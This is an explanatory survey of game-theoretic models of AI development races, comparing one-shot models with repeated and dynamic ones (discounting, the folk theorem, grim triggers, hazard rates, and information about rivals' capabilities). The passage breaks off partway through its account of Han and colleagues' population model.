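# One-shot and dynamic models of AI races: what learning and repeated interaction change

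## What race models are, and what a single round leaves out

In an AI race, companies or states compete to build more capable artificial intelligence before their rivals do, and going faster means taking less care over safety. Researchers study these races with game theory, the mathematics of decisions whose outcomes depend on what others decide. Most of their models have only two or three players and a few numbers for the size of the prize and the danger. Researchers use them to work out how much safety the players will give up for speed, and what would lead them to give up less.

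At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, said he thought he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, agreed, but added that an enforceable agreement to slow down together is very hard to get. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) starts from this exchange. If nobody can enforce a joint slowdown, any restraint has to come from each side's expectations about how the other will respond, and in some race models neither side can respond.

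### The parts of a race model

The players can be firms or governments. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026), three laboratories compete for commercial leadership, while in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023), states compete to field a dangerous military technology. Each player chooses between speed and safety. Racing means developing at full speed, and pacing means advancing capability no faster than safety. Some models offer only these two options, while others treat the choice as a matter of degree. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026), for example, firms divide a limited stock of resources between speed and safety.

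Speed raises a country's chance of winning the prize, but by less when the outcome depends more on luck. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models two countries that each choose to race or to join a moratorium. If both pause, a country with a lead of Δ wins with probability 1/(1 + e^(−Δ/σ)), where σ measures how uncertain the technology is. If only one races, it lowers its safety level from 1 to 0.85, which adds 0.15/σ to the Δ/σ in that formula. When the two start level, racing alone raises a country's chance of winning from 50 percent to about 82 percent if σ is 0.1, but only to about 54 percent if σ is 1.

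Critics of this approach, writing in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, object that the word "race" implies a finish line and that AI competition has none. The objection is fair for models with one final prize, but it applies less when firms earn a continuing profit that rises with their own capability and falls with their rival's, as in Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (2026).

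The last part of a race model is the danger. Economists modelled patent races for decades before AI race models appeared, but most AI race models add a disaster that wipes out every player's payoff, including the payoffs of those who took care. A player who speeds up therefore gets the whole benefit of a better chance at the prize but bears only part of the added risk. In the main version of Han, Pereira and colleagues' *To regulate or not* (2019), however, a developer who skips safety steps risks a setback that doesn't harm its rivals.

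### One round of the game

A game between two developers, A and B, with two options each shows the basic problem. The first number in each cell is A's payoff and the second is B's.

| | B paces | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A paces** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **A races** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

The numbers are illustrative, but a simple example can produce them. Suppose the prize is worth 6 and a disaster leaves everyone with nothing. If both developers pace, they share the prize safely and get 3 each. If only one races, it takes the whole prize but runs a one-in-six risk of disaster, so its expected payoff is 5 and its rival gets 0. If both race, they cut so many corners that the chance of disaster rises to two in three. Each then has a one-in-three chance of getting its half of the prize, for an expected payoff of 1.

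If B paces, A gets 3 by pacing or 5 by racing. If B races, A gets 0 by pacing or 1 by racing. Racing is better for A in both cases, and the same reasoning holds for B. Both race and get 1 each, though they would have gotten 3 each if both had paced.

Game theorists call this outcome a Nash equilibrium, meaning a set of choices from which no player can gain by changing only its own. If both race, a developer that switches to pacing loses 1. The game has no other Nash equilibrium, because if both pace, either can gain 2 by switching to racing, and if only one races, the other can gain 1 by racing too.

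The game is a version of the prisoner's dilemma, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) defines by the order of its four payoffs. From highest to lowest, they are the payoffs for racing alone, joint restraint, mutual racing, and pacing alone. Only the order matters in a single round, so raising the lone racer's payoff from 5 to 500 would change nothing. Each developer needs to know only its own payoffs to see that racing is the better choice. Talking beforehand does not change this, because a developer that has promised to pace, and believes its rival will too, still gets more by racing.

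### Adding time, risk and belief

When the same developers play this game repeatedly, economists call it a repeated game and call the one-round version the stage game. Repeated games are a type of dynamic game, in which players choose over time and can base their choices on what has already happened. In a dynamic game, the stage can also change from round to round, for example if one developer pulls ahead or the technology becomes more dangerous.

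Players usually care less about later payoffs than about present ones. The discount factor δ, between 0 and 1, is the weight a player puts on the next round's payoff relative to this round's. A payoff of 3 in every round forever is worth 3/(1 − δ) today, which is 30 when δ is 0.9 and 6 when δ is 0.5. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, John Nash pointed out that discounting is equivalent to a fixed chance that the game ends after each round. A δ of 0.9 can therefore describe a perfectly patient developer who sees a 10 percent chance that the current round is the last.

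In an AI race, a disaster can end the game. Many models run in continuous time and describe this danger with a hazard rate, λ, the chance of disaster per unit of time, given that none has happened yet. If λ is constant, the probability of surviving to time t is exp(−λt). In Gan's example, a hazard of 1 percent a month for a year accumulates to 0.12, which gives a chance of disaster of about 11 percent. Over ten years at the same rate, the chance would be about 70 percent. If a player also discounts the future at a rate r, a payoff at time t has the weight exp(−(r + λ)t), so a constant hazard lowers the value of future payoffs just as a higher interest rate would.

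Models differ on where the hazard comes from, and this determines what a pause can achieve. In *Racing to Ruin*, developing the technology creates the hazard, so the hazard stops when development stops. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, the hazard depends on how far the leading firm's capability exceeds a safety threshold that rises at a steady rate, so a firm that pauses above the threshold stays exposed until the threshold catches up. Gan includes both kinds of hazard.

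Players may also be unsure how dangerous the technology is. They revise their belief in a hypothesis H after seeing evidence E by Bayes' rule: P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E). Suppose a developer thinks the technology is equally likely to be very dangerous or fairly safe, and puts the chance of a serious accident within a year at 20 percent if it is very dangerous and 5 percent if it is fairly safe. After one such accident, the developer should raise its probability that the technology is very dangerous from 50 to 80 percent.

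When a race unfolds over time, a rival must also judge which threats to believe. Suppose a state threatens to destroy a competitor's data centres if the competitor races, although carrying out the attack would hurt the state more than letting the race go on. If the competitor believes the threat and holds back, neither side gains by changing its strategy, so the result is a Nash equilibrium, even though it depends on a threat the state would not want to carry out. Subgame-perfect equilibrium, which Reinhard Selten proposed in 1965, rules this out by requiring that no player could gain by departing from its strategy after any history, including histories in which someone has already deviated. In the game above, a threat to race in every later round if a rival races passes this test, because racing is the best reply to a rival who races.

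### Three kinds of strategy

A strategy in a one-shot game is a single choice, while in a dynamic game it is a plan that gives an action for every situation that might come up. These plans differ in the information they use.

An open-loop strategy is a plan that depends only on time, not on what rivals do later. In Gan's model, each laboratory follows a simple one, picking a share of its computing power for capability research and keeping to it for the whole period. The period lasts 18 months at full speed, but the model is still a one-shot game because the laboratories choose only once. A game becomes dynamic when players can respond to one another, regardless of how long it lasts.

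A Markov strategy depends only on the current state of the race, such as who leads and by how much. Under one such strategy in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, a trailing firm races until it draws level, and two firms that are level exactly at the safety threshold advance together at the speed of safety research. A subgame-perfect equilibrium in Markov strategies is called a Markov perfect equilibrium.

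A history-dependent strategy can use everything that has happened. Han and colleagues include a player who acts safely in the first round and then copies its rival's previous move. Under the harsher grim trigger, a player shows restraint until the first breach and races forever after. Suppose one developer cheats and the other catches up, so that the two are level again. A Markov strategy prescribes the same action as if nobody had cheated, whereas a grim trigger prescribes racing.

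### What a single choice leaves out

In a static race, such as the one in Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), teams set their safety levels once. Fudenberg and Koh note that questions of observing a rival and coordinating over time do not arise in such a race. Static races also leave out several other features of real AI development.

One thing a single-round model leaves out is learning how hard it is to align AI, which means getting a system to pursue the goals its developers intend. A developer might discover halfway through that the problem is easier or much harder than it had thought. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, studies when states deploy a technology before they have learned how to reduce its risks, which is only a question if they can wait. Firms can also learn from each other's mistakes. In *AI Safety and Competition*, by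 Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), a firm can delay its release and watch what happens to a rival's. Some of this learning may come from a warning shot, a harmful but survivable event that gives information about the chance of a much worse one, but a player in a single-round model has already made its only choice and cannot respond.

AI companies release their systems in successive steps, and each release earns a company money and lets rivals see some of its progress. Han and colleagues model this as a race of many rounds, with a small benefit in each and a large prize at the end. In their main example, a careless developer moves 1.5 times as fast, so it finishes a 100-round race in about 67 rounds. Danger can also build up over the rounds, which a payoff table for a single round cannot capture. In the race game in *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), an unsafe move beats a safe one in any single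 round, but each unsafe move adds to the risk that the eventual winner loses everything it has earned. Releases are an imperfect signal of progress, because a company may have a stronger model internally than the one it sells. The monitoring lag is the time between a company changing course and its rivals finding out.

A one-shot model also leaves out reputation, because there are no earlier rounds. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), a study of a short race game, lists reputational concerns, repeated public signals and uncertain capabilities among the features of real competition that its design simplifies. In a longer game, a developer may wonder whether its rival is a commitment type, meaning a player who sticks to one behaviour, such as never stopping, regardless of the consequences.

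Finally, rivals can bargain more than once. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) models a pact in which the trailing state gives up one kind of technology, the leader shares other discoveries in return, and no outside body enforces the deal. Either side may want different terms when the gap between them changes.

Researchers disagree about how much all this changes the prediction that both sides race. One-shot models are still useful because a single choice isolates the incentive to go faster. Researchers who let the players respond to each other hold four main views. The first is that repeated play can sustain tacit restraint through expectations and the threat of retaliation, without a binding agreement. The second is that a decisive prize, a gain so large that it ends the competition, undoes this restraint because the winner need not fear any later round. *Strategic Preemption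 Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) takes this view, and treats a catastrophe that hits winner and loser alike as canceling out of the decision to race. The third is that shared danger can make rivals pace themselves, since a high enough risk would push the lone racer's payoff of 5 below the payoff of 3 that each side gets when both pace themselves. The fourth emphasizes learning, and holds that what players find out about the risk along the way changes how they race.

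Much of the disagreement is about facts, such as whether developers and states adjust to each other's progress at all and how quickly anyone would notice a rival's slowdown or breach. It is also unclear whether warning shots change behaviour, whether a developer can build a reputation for restraint or toughness, and whether rivals can keep renegotiating as the lead shifts. Experimenters have begun to study how people and language models play race games.

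## The case for one-shot models

A one-shot model suits a race in which the decisive choice comes only once. The race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do most or all of the thinking that economic and military tasks require, may come close to this. In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a report from the research organisation RAND, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) call the arrival of AGI a one-time event that ends the game, although they expect countries and firms to keep revising their strategies until then. In a repeated game, a threat to race next year might restrain a rival, but it won't deter a developer who expects to have won by then.

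Developers also commit early, ordering chips and building data centres long before they train a model on them and without seeing their rivals' plans. Game theorists treat such choices as simultaneous even when they are made months apart, because neither side knows the other's choice when it makes its own. The argument is weaker for the release of a finished model, because a company can postpone it up to the last day.

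A small model also makes it easier to see which assumption produces a result. Armstrong and colleagues concede in a footnote that they could have modelled a dynamic process "rather than rushing straight to the Nash equilibrium", but they think the simple version is enough to give useful insights. They suggest that real teams might reach that equilibrium by repeatedly cutting safety a little in response to one another, until no team gains by cutting further. If so, a one-shot model still predicts the right end point, even though it leaves out the steps that lead there.

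### Skill, recklessness and information

Armstrong and colleagues' model, published as a report in 2013 and as a journal article in 2016, has several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, which is a random number between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus s wins. The winner's project succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team gets 1 if its own AI succeeds, 1 − e if a rival's AI succeeds, and 0 if there is a disaster, where e stands for enmity. If e is 0, a team doesn't mind who wins, and if e is 1, a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster.

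Dropping every precaution adds 1 to a team's score, so μ measures how much skill matters compared with recklessness. If μ is 2, the gap between the strongest and weakest possible teams is twice what a team can gain by dropping every precaution.

Suppose first that no team knows any team's capability, including its own. Each of the n teams then has a 1/n chance of winning. If a team lowers its safety level s by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning is worth s × e more to it than a rival's win. The cut also adds a disaster risk of ε in the cases where the team would have won anyway, which happen with probability 1/n. The gain and the added risk balance at s = μ/(en). If μ/(en) is above 1, the teams take every precaution.

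If each team knows its own capability but not the others', weaker teams take more risk. With two teams and e = 1, a team with capability x chooses s = x/2, so a team with capability 2 chooses full safety and a team with capability 0.5 chooses a safety level of only 0.25. If everyone knows everyone's capability, the leader's safety depends on its margin Δ over the runner-up, and it chooses s = Δ/e, up to a maximum of 1. With e = 1 and a lead of 0.25, the leader chooses a safety level of only 0.25, because at any higher level the runner-up could overtake it while still taking some precautions.

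The formulas give these chances of disaster when μ is 2:

| What the teams know | Two teams, e = 1 | Two teams, e = 0.5 | Five teams, e = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No capabilities | 0% | 0% | 60% |
| Their own capability | 33% | 19% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 23% | 67% |

Less enmity makes the race safer, and in this example more teams make it more dangerous. Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that knowledge adds danger too. In their model, the race is always safest when teams know no one's strength, not even their own. With full enmity, public knowledge is at least as dangerous as private knowledge, because a strong team that knows it has a close rival will cut corners, while a strong team that knows only its own strength has little reason to.

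Whether public or private knowledge of capabilities is riskier can change with μ and e. If both are 0.5, the risk is 67 percent when capabilities are public and 78 percent when they are private. Adding teams can also lower the risk instead of raising it. When teams know only their own capability, e is 0.5 and μ is 6, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from about 2 percent to 0.5 percent, because the winner is less likely to be a weak team taking chances.

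### When luck matters

Armstrong and colleagues assume that the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu and colleagues relax this assumption for a race between two states. Their decisiveness parameter m sets how reliably the better performer wins. It is the inverse of the uncertainty σ in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* If m is 6, a state that leads by 0.1 wins about 65 percent of the time. As m approaches infinity, the better performer always wins, and the model reproduces the results of Armstrong and colleagues.

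Decisive races are usually more dangerous, because a state gives up safety only if doing so meaningfully improves its chances of winning. Emery-Xu and colleagues also find that races in which no state knows any capabilities remain at least as safe as races in which each state knows only its own. Whether public knowledge is safer than private knowledge, though, depends on the race's decisiveness, m. In the example they plot, with μ = 1.44 and enmity at 0.9, public knowledge is more dangerous when m is above 6 and safer when it is below. When a small edge settles the race, two close rivals who know they are close cut safety sharply. Once luck plays a larger part, that edge matters less and both quickly become more careful. States that know only their own capabilities adjust more slowly.

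Emery-Xu and colleagues use two Cold War cases to illustrate how information affects races. In 1957 the Soviet Union claimed to be mass-producing missiles. The United States believed it was far behind and built quickly, and by 1961 it had 40 missiles to the Soviet Union's 4. They interpret this as a race under private information, in which a state that thinks it is weak takes risks. They treat the space race as a race under public information, because the launch of Sputnik showed everyone that the two programmes were close.

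These cases illustrate the model but do little to test it. The missile build-up was partly a contest over the size of arsenals, which the authors distinguish from a race for a new technology. The American reaction to Sputnik was a response to a rival in the middle of a race, which is hard to represent in a game where each side chooses once.

They also consider a race in which the loser's carelessness can cause a disaster too, for instance because both states run dangerous tests. This makes the race more dangerous, since each state bears the full burden of its own precautions but shares the benefit with its rival.

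### Firms that race at a loss

In the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, dividing a fixed pool of resources among more firms increases the share spent on speed rather than safety. AGI then arrives sooner, and its arrival is more likely to end in catastrophe.

Their most striking result is that firms race even when the expected value of achieving AGI is negative, which happens once the number of firms passes a critical level. Wioletta Dziuda, one of the economists, explained in an article from the University of Chicago's public policy school (UChicago Harris, 2026) that a catastrophe hits a firm whether or not it takes part, so it may as well compete and hope to win.

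Suppose, for example, that the prize is worth 6 and a catastrophe costs every firm 10, including firms that stay out. The chance of catastrophe is 20 percent if four firms race and 18 percent if three do. If all four race, each expects 0.25 × 0.8 × 6 − 0.2 × 10, which is −0.8. A firm that drops out while the others race expects −1.8. All four would be better off if nobody raced, but none gains by dropping out alone.

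More money or computing power per firm always brings AGI sooner, but its effect on safety depends on the critical size. When there are few firms, extra resources can also make AGI safer, because each firm has room to invest in safety as well as speed, but when there are many, they make a catastrophe more likely. A cap on computing power could therefore increase the risk in a market with two or three developers and reduce it in a crowded one. The economists also find that a firm that can credibly commit to going slower may lead its competitors to slow down too, which can leave every firm better off. Bueno de Mesquita adds that this may be why some firms call for regulation, since a rule that binds everyone relieves the pressure to keep up.

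Whether more competitors mean more danger is unsettled. Polborn, one of the same three economists, built another model (2025) in which the danger appears as soon as there are two competitors, and adding more makes them less reckless. The two models have opposite implications for a government deciding whether to let AI companies merge. Because both models are small, the government can at least check whose assumptions are closer to its own market.

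### Is the race a prisoner's dilemma?

The example in the previous section was a prisoner's dilemma, but a one-shot model can also have an equilibrium in which both sides hold back. Abraham and colleagues show when each case arises. In their model, one of two countries is certain to develop AGI, and each chooses between a baseline speed and an accelerated one. The first to develop it receives A, and the other receives B. A country that keeps to the baseline while its rival accelerates comes first with probability x, less than one half. If either accelerates, both lose c because of the added danger.

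A country that accelerates alone improves its chance of coming first from 0.5 to 1 − x, so it expects to gain (0.5 − x)(A − B). If this is more than c, accelerating is the better choice whatever the rival does. If it is less than c, accelerating is the best reply only to a rival who also accelerates. Suppose A is 10, B is 2 and x is 0.25, so that accelerating alone is worth 2 before the cost. The first country's payoffs are then:

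| | c = 1 | c = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Both keep to the baseline | 6 | 6 |
| Only the first country accelerates | 7 | 5 |
| Only the second country accelerates | 3 | 1 |
| Both accelerate | 5 | 3 |

The game is a prisoner's dilemma when c = 1 and a coordination game when c = 3. In the coordination game, both countries do best at the baseline and neither gains by being the only one to leave it, but if one expects the other to accelerate, it will accelerate too. For the game to be a coordination game, the cost only has to exceed the part of the first-mover advantage, which is 8 here, that a country can expect to win by accelerating alone.

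Racing stays an equilibrium even at a high cost because the model assumes the cost is the same whether one country accelerates or both do. Once the rival has accelerated, joining in adds no danger. Abraham and colleagues list this assumption among those they would like to relax. If a second racer added enough danger, a country might prefer to hold back even against a rival who was racing.

In 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued that an arms control agreement on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, would be extremely unstable because breaking out of it would be too easy and too tempting. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) set out this kind of reasoning as a prisoner's dilemma in *Against racing to AGI* and reject it, arguing that racing is not in a country's own interest. Katja Grace, who had questioned the arms race comparison in TIME, similarly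 writes in *AI as a Trojan horse race* (2026) that it isn't clear that going fast is good for the racer, even from a selfish point of view.

A 2026 forum post, *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, assigns payoffs to the possible outcomes. If neither side builds superintelligence, both get 0. If one side wins with an AI it can control, it gains W and the other side loses W. If the winner loses control, both sides lose D. When the chance of losing control is below W/(W + D), each side does better by building no matter what the other does, so the game is a prisoner's dilemma. Above that point it is a stag hunt, a coordination game named after hunters who can catch a stag only together but can each catch a rabbit alone. If D is nine times W, the game changes at a 10 percent chance of losing control.

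The post replies to Hunter Ash, a commentator who claimed that deterrence fails unless the chance of doom is well above 50 percent. As the post points out, the crossover doesn't depend on how bad it is to lose the race, but the trust needed for a pause does. Suppose there is a 20 percent chance of losing control, a gain of 1 from winning and a loss of 9 from catastrophe. If losing the race means a loss of 1, a side should pause when it thinks its rival is at least 44 percent likely to pause too. If it means a loss of 5, the threshold rises to about 71 percent. People who fear defeat can therefore accept that the game is a stag hunt and still want strong verification before they pause.

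### Four strategic worlds

The most detailed one-shot case for restraint is *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, by Edward Roussel and colleagues. In their model, a country that wins by racing has a 15 percent chance of losing control of superintelligence, a figure based on surveys of AI researchers. They set the value of a safe win at 1 and the harm from losing control at C. Unlike Armstrong and colleagues, they allow C to be greater than 1, so a catastrophe can harm a country more than a safe win would benefit it.

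This gives four possible "worlds". In Preemption, both countries race. In Trust, they either both pause or both race, depending on what each expects of the other. In Subversion, the leader pauses and the laggard races, since the laggard has more to gain from cutting corners. In Safe Harmony, both pause. If the winner takes everything and σ is 0.1, their formulas give the following results:

| C | Countries level | One country ahead by 0.2 |
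|---|---|---|
| 1 | Preemption | Preemption |
| 3 | Trust | Subversion |
| 5 | Trust | Safe Harmony |
| 10 | Safe Harmony | Safe Harmony |

When the countries are level, a mutual pause becomes stable once C passes about 1.6. More technological uncertainty lowers this threshold, to about 0.8 if σ is 0.2, because a sprint is then less likely to succeed. A smaller prize also lowers it, but a lower estimate of the danger raises it. If racing carried a 5 percent risk, a mutual pause would need a C of about 2.9 to be stable, even though racing would also give a smaller boost in speed.

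For people who regard human extinction as many times worse than losing a race, these are low thresholds. But the model depends on how governments see the cost, and Roussel and colleagues think the room for a moratorium currently looks limited. They argue that it is growing, and point to polls, the 2023 open letter that called for a six-month pause and drew more than 30,000 signatures, and the declaration that 28 countries signed at the Bletchley Park summit that year. These are signs of concern, but governments can be concerned about a danger and still race. *The Selfish Moratorium*, a plain-language account of the paper from the Chair Ethics and AI at KU Leuven, treats whether the conditions for a moratorium hold today as a separate question.

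### Players who never learn or respond

The obvious objection to one-shot models is that players choose only once, so they can't learn along the way or respond to a rival. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue against racing partly because it makes opponents more likely to race. A simultaneous game can't represent this effect, because each player takes the other's choice as given.

Roussel and colleagues accept that modelling a race as a sequence of moves would be more realistic. They guess that a pause would then make sense until further safety work was worth less than getting ahead of the rival. But they argue that every addition makes a model harder to understand and may narrow the range of cases it covers. A dynamic model also needs assumptions about what rivals can see, how patient they are and how they punish each other, and its results can depend on those assumptions.

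Abraham and colleagues also tested how a longer horizon changes their result. In one version, countries choose a speed once and keep to it over many rounds, AGI may arrive in any round, and each round without it brings a smaller return. With the numbers above and c = 1, accelerating alone brings a net gain of 1. If the chance of AGI in each round is 10 percent, restraint is stable when keeping to the baseline earns a country about 0.11 more per round than accelerating would. The required difference rises to 1 at a 50 percent chance and 9 at 90 percent. The sooner AGI is likely to arrive, the more the game resembles the one-shot version. If accelerating also earns more in the rounds before AGI, as it may for a company selling its models, the extra rounds make restraint harder.

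This supports using one-shot models for the last stretch of a race, but gives little support for using them for the years before. The finding about information is the most open to challenge. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, knowing every team's capability makes the leader careful when its lead is wide and reckless when it is narrow, and with full enmity the recklessness at least cancels out the care. Abraham and colleagues point out that in a game with many rounds, a country can punish a breach only if it can detect one. The same openness that makes close rivals reckless in a one-shot race may allow them to hold back when they can respond to each other, a benefit that a single-choice model leaves out.

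## The case that repeated play can sustain restraint

Two developers who expect to meet again can each make the other's future payoff depend on what it does now. In the game from the first section, joint pacing gives each developer 3, a lone racer gets 5 while its rival gets 0, and mutual racing gives each 1. Suppose the developers play this game repeatedly, see each other's previous move, and both follow a grim trigger strategy, pacing until either one races and then racing forever.

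If both keep to this plan, each earns 3 in every round, which is worth 3/(1 − δ) today. A developer that breaks it gets 5 once and then 1 in every later round, because its rival now races too. That is worth 5 + δ/(1 − δ). Pacing is at least as good when

3/(1 − δ) ≥ 5 + δ/(1 − δ)

Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ gives 3 ≥ 5 − 4δ, so δ must be at least (5 − 3)/(5 − 1), or 0.5. The threat is also credible, because racing is the best reply when the other player races.

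The size of the temptation to race matters in repeated play, unlike in a single round. Raising the lone racer's payoff from 5 to 500 raises the discount factor required to sustain restraint from 0.5 to about 0.996.

### The folk theorem

The economist James Friedman published the general version of this argument in 1971. If an outcome gives every player more than a Nash equilibrium of the one-round game does, sufficiently patient players can sustain it by threatening to go back to that equilibrium forever. Fudenberg and Maskin (1986) proved more broadly, in *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information*, that two sufficiently patient players can sustain any feasible payoffs that give each more than its minimax payoff, the lowest payoff its rival can force on it. With three or more players, the theorem needs an extra condition that lets players reward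 those who carried out a punishment. Economists call such results folk theorems because game theorists knew the idea before anyone published a proof.

An AI race doesn't repeat the same game, because leads widen and the technology becomes more dangerous. In 1995 Prajit Dutta extended the folk theorem to games in which today's choices change tomorrow's game. His main condition is, roughly, that the payoffs players can reach in the long run, and the ones they can force on each other, don't depend on the current state of the game. A race in which a laggard can always catch up may satisfy this condition, but one that can end in extinction or in a lead nobody can close does not.

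### Do AI developers meet the conditions?

The longer a breach goes undetected, the more patient the players must be to sustain restraint. If the cheater collects 5 for k rounds before its rival responds, restraint requires δ^k ≥ 0.5, meaning that payoffs in the round when punishment begins must count for at least half as much as today's. The minimum discount factor is therefore the k-th root of 0.5, which is 0.71 for two rounds and 0.84 for four.

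For an AI developer, the main reason to discount the future may be the chance that the race ends. If that chance is 20 percent a round, an otherwise patient developer has a discount factor δ of 0.8 and will pace if a breach would bring at most three rounds of gain before rivals respond. How long a breach would stay hidden in practice depends on how much rivals can see of each other's unreleased models.

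*The Folk Theorem with Imperfect Public Information* (Fudenberg, Levine and Maskin, 1994) shows that the theorem can hold even when players can't see each other's choices, only public outcomes that depend partly on chance. Its central condition is that deviations by different players must produce different patterns of outcomes. A surprisingly strong model release meets this condition because everyone knows which company released the model. An industry-wide leak of dangerous capabilities might not, if nobody can tell which laboratory was careless.

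Restraint is also easier to sustain when there are few players and they can't escape each other. Fleischmann, Fragkia and Berker (2025), in *Beyond Symmetry in Repeated Games with Restarts*, study players who can leave and start again with a stranger. If newcomers' histories are hidden, a cheater can exploit one partner after another, leaving each time before being punished. Leading AI developers can't do this, because there are few of them and they know one another. Fudenberg and Koh recount that after Dario Amodei called for slowing development in September 2026, Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk soon voiced support.

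Even so, each extra developer makes a grim trigger more fragile. Racing punishes the developers who kept to the plan as well as the one that broke it, so a single reckless entrant can end restraint for everyone.

The race's end date must also be uncertain. If everyone knows which round is the last, nobody can punish a breach in it afterwards, so the threat of punishment can't sustain restraint in that round or, by backward induction, in any earlier one. Nobody knows exactly when a race to AGI will end, so AI developers seem to meet this condition for now. It becomes harder to meet as they come to agree that the end is close.

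### When punishment endangers the punisher

The hardest condition to meet is that the threat of punishment be credible. A developer that punishes a breach by racing also endangers itself, and if the danger is great enough, it would rather let the breach pass. The threat will not deter a rival that expects this.

Fudenberg and Koh work out when the threat is credible for two firms that can change their speed at any moment. Suppose that racing raises a firm's own profit at a rate of 40 percent a year and lowers its rival's at a rate of 20 percent, and that safety research advances at half the speed of racing. Profits then grow at 20 percent a year if both firms race and 10 percent if both pace. If the hazard is constant whenever the leading firm is above the safety threshold, both firms prefer pacing once the hazard exceeds 0.10 a year, because the danger then outweighs the extra growth from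 racing.

After a breach, a firm that is behind or level gains no safety by slowing down, because the leader's capability sets the hazard. A punisher that is ahead is tempted to forgive, because pacing for a while at the safety threshold would avoid the hazard. But pacing would also give up half of its 40 percent growth rate, so it carries out the threat to race forever as long as the hazard is at most 0.20 a year. When the hazard is between 0.10 and 0.20, this threat, known as a grim trigger, can keep two firms pacing permanently if they start level at the threshold. The condition requires no minimum patience, because each firm sees a breach at once and the cheater never gets to race alone for a round. Above 0.20 the threat is no longer credible, although firms may then pace for other reasons.

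The threat is harder to believe if a second racer adds a lot of danger. In the game at the start of this section, the chance of disaster is one in six with one racer and two in three with two. Suppose a disaster costs each developer 6 on top of the lost prize. The expected payoffs become:

| | B paces | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A paces** | 3, 3 | −1, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, −1 | −3, −3 |

Racing alone is still tempting. But when its rival races, a developer now loses 1 by pacing instead of 3 by racing, so the grim trigger fails.

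Fudenberg and Maskin's two-player strategy can repair it. After a breach, both developers race for a fixed number of rounds and then return to pacing. If either refuses to race, the punishment starts again. With a one-round punishment, a developer that cheats gains 1 now and loses 6 in the next round. A developer that refuses to punish gains 2 now and also loses 6 in the next round. Neither choice leaves the developer better off if δ is at least one third.

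That calculation assumes the game continues after a disaster. If a disaster ends the game, δ must be at least about 0.54, which is still not very demanding. The threat is hard to believe, though, because a wronged developer must be willing to run a two-in-three risk of disaster to keep it up, and its rival must expect it to do so. Retaliation that doesn't add to the danger, such as refusing to share research, would be easier to believe.

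### Many equilibria

The folk theorem shows that patient players can sustain restraint, but it does not imply that they will. Under the theorem, an infinitely repeated game has many equilibrium outcomes (Rasmusen, 1992). In the original game, racing in every round is still an equilibrium, however patient the developers are.

The threat of retaliation can also sustain cooperation that is more dangerous than pacing. Fudenberg and Koh find cases in which two firms can earn more than they would by pacing if they take turns developing beyond the safety threshold, each holding back during the other's turn. With the growth rates above, this is possible at a hazard of 0.12 and a discount rate of 0.25 a year.

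If both developers expect restraint, the threat can sustain it, but the threat does not create that expectation. That has to come from outside the theorem, for example from public statements or past conduct.

### A race with a finish line

Folk theorems usually assume that payoffs continue forever. Han and colleagues instead model a race that ends, and ask whether copying a rival's behaviour can still keep it safe. Two developers need W rounds of work to reach supremacy in some field. In each round, a developer acts safely, at a cost of 1 and a speed of 1, or unsafely, at no cost and a speed of 1.5. They divide a market worth 4 per round in proportion to their speed. Two safe developers therefore earn 1 each per round, and two unsafe ones earn 2 each. In a mixed pair, the unsafe developer earns 2.4 and the safe one 0.6. The first to finish also wins a prize of 10,000, which they split if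 they tie.

A developer that is always unsafe faces a probability p_r of a disaster that wipes out everything it has earned, and one that is unsafe half the time faces half that risk. In each round, somebody may also discover the unsafe work. The developer then earns nothing in that round, and a safe rival takes the whole market.

In a single round, two unsafe developers do better than two safe ones, so the round is not a prisoner's dilemma. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, which uses the same payoffs per round, classifies it as a Deadlock game. The dilemma appears only over the whole race, as the risk accumulates. In that experiment, a developer's expected payoff is 59 if both are always safe and 68, before accounting for risk, if both are always unsafe, so joint safety is better once the risk exceeds about 13 percent.

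Han and colleagues compare three strategies: always safe, always unsafe, and the copier from the first section, which starts safe. If p_r is 55 percent and nobody ever discovers unsafe work, their formulas give the following average payoffs per round:

| | 100 rounds | 1,000,000 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Both always safe, or both copiers | 51 | 1.0 |
| Always unsafe, against an always-safe rival | 69 | 1.1 |
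| Always unsafe, against a copier | 68 | 0.9 |
| Both always unsafe | 35 | 0.9 |

In the short race, the prize is worth 100 per round and outweighs everything else. The copier falls half a step behind its careless rival in the first round, then moves just as fast but never catches up. The rival takes the whole prize, and retaliation lowers its payoff only from 69 to 68. In the long race, the prize is worth a hundredth per round, and the market matters most. Carelessness still earns a higher payoff than safety against a developer that is always safe, but not against a copier.

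### Which strategies spread

Han and colleagues model a population of 100 developers who tend to copy those with higher payoffs and occasionally switch strategies at random. They calculate how common each strategy becomes in the long run rather than looking for an equilibrium.

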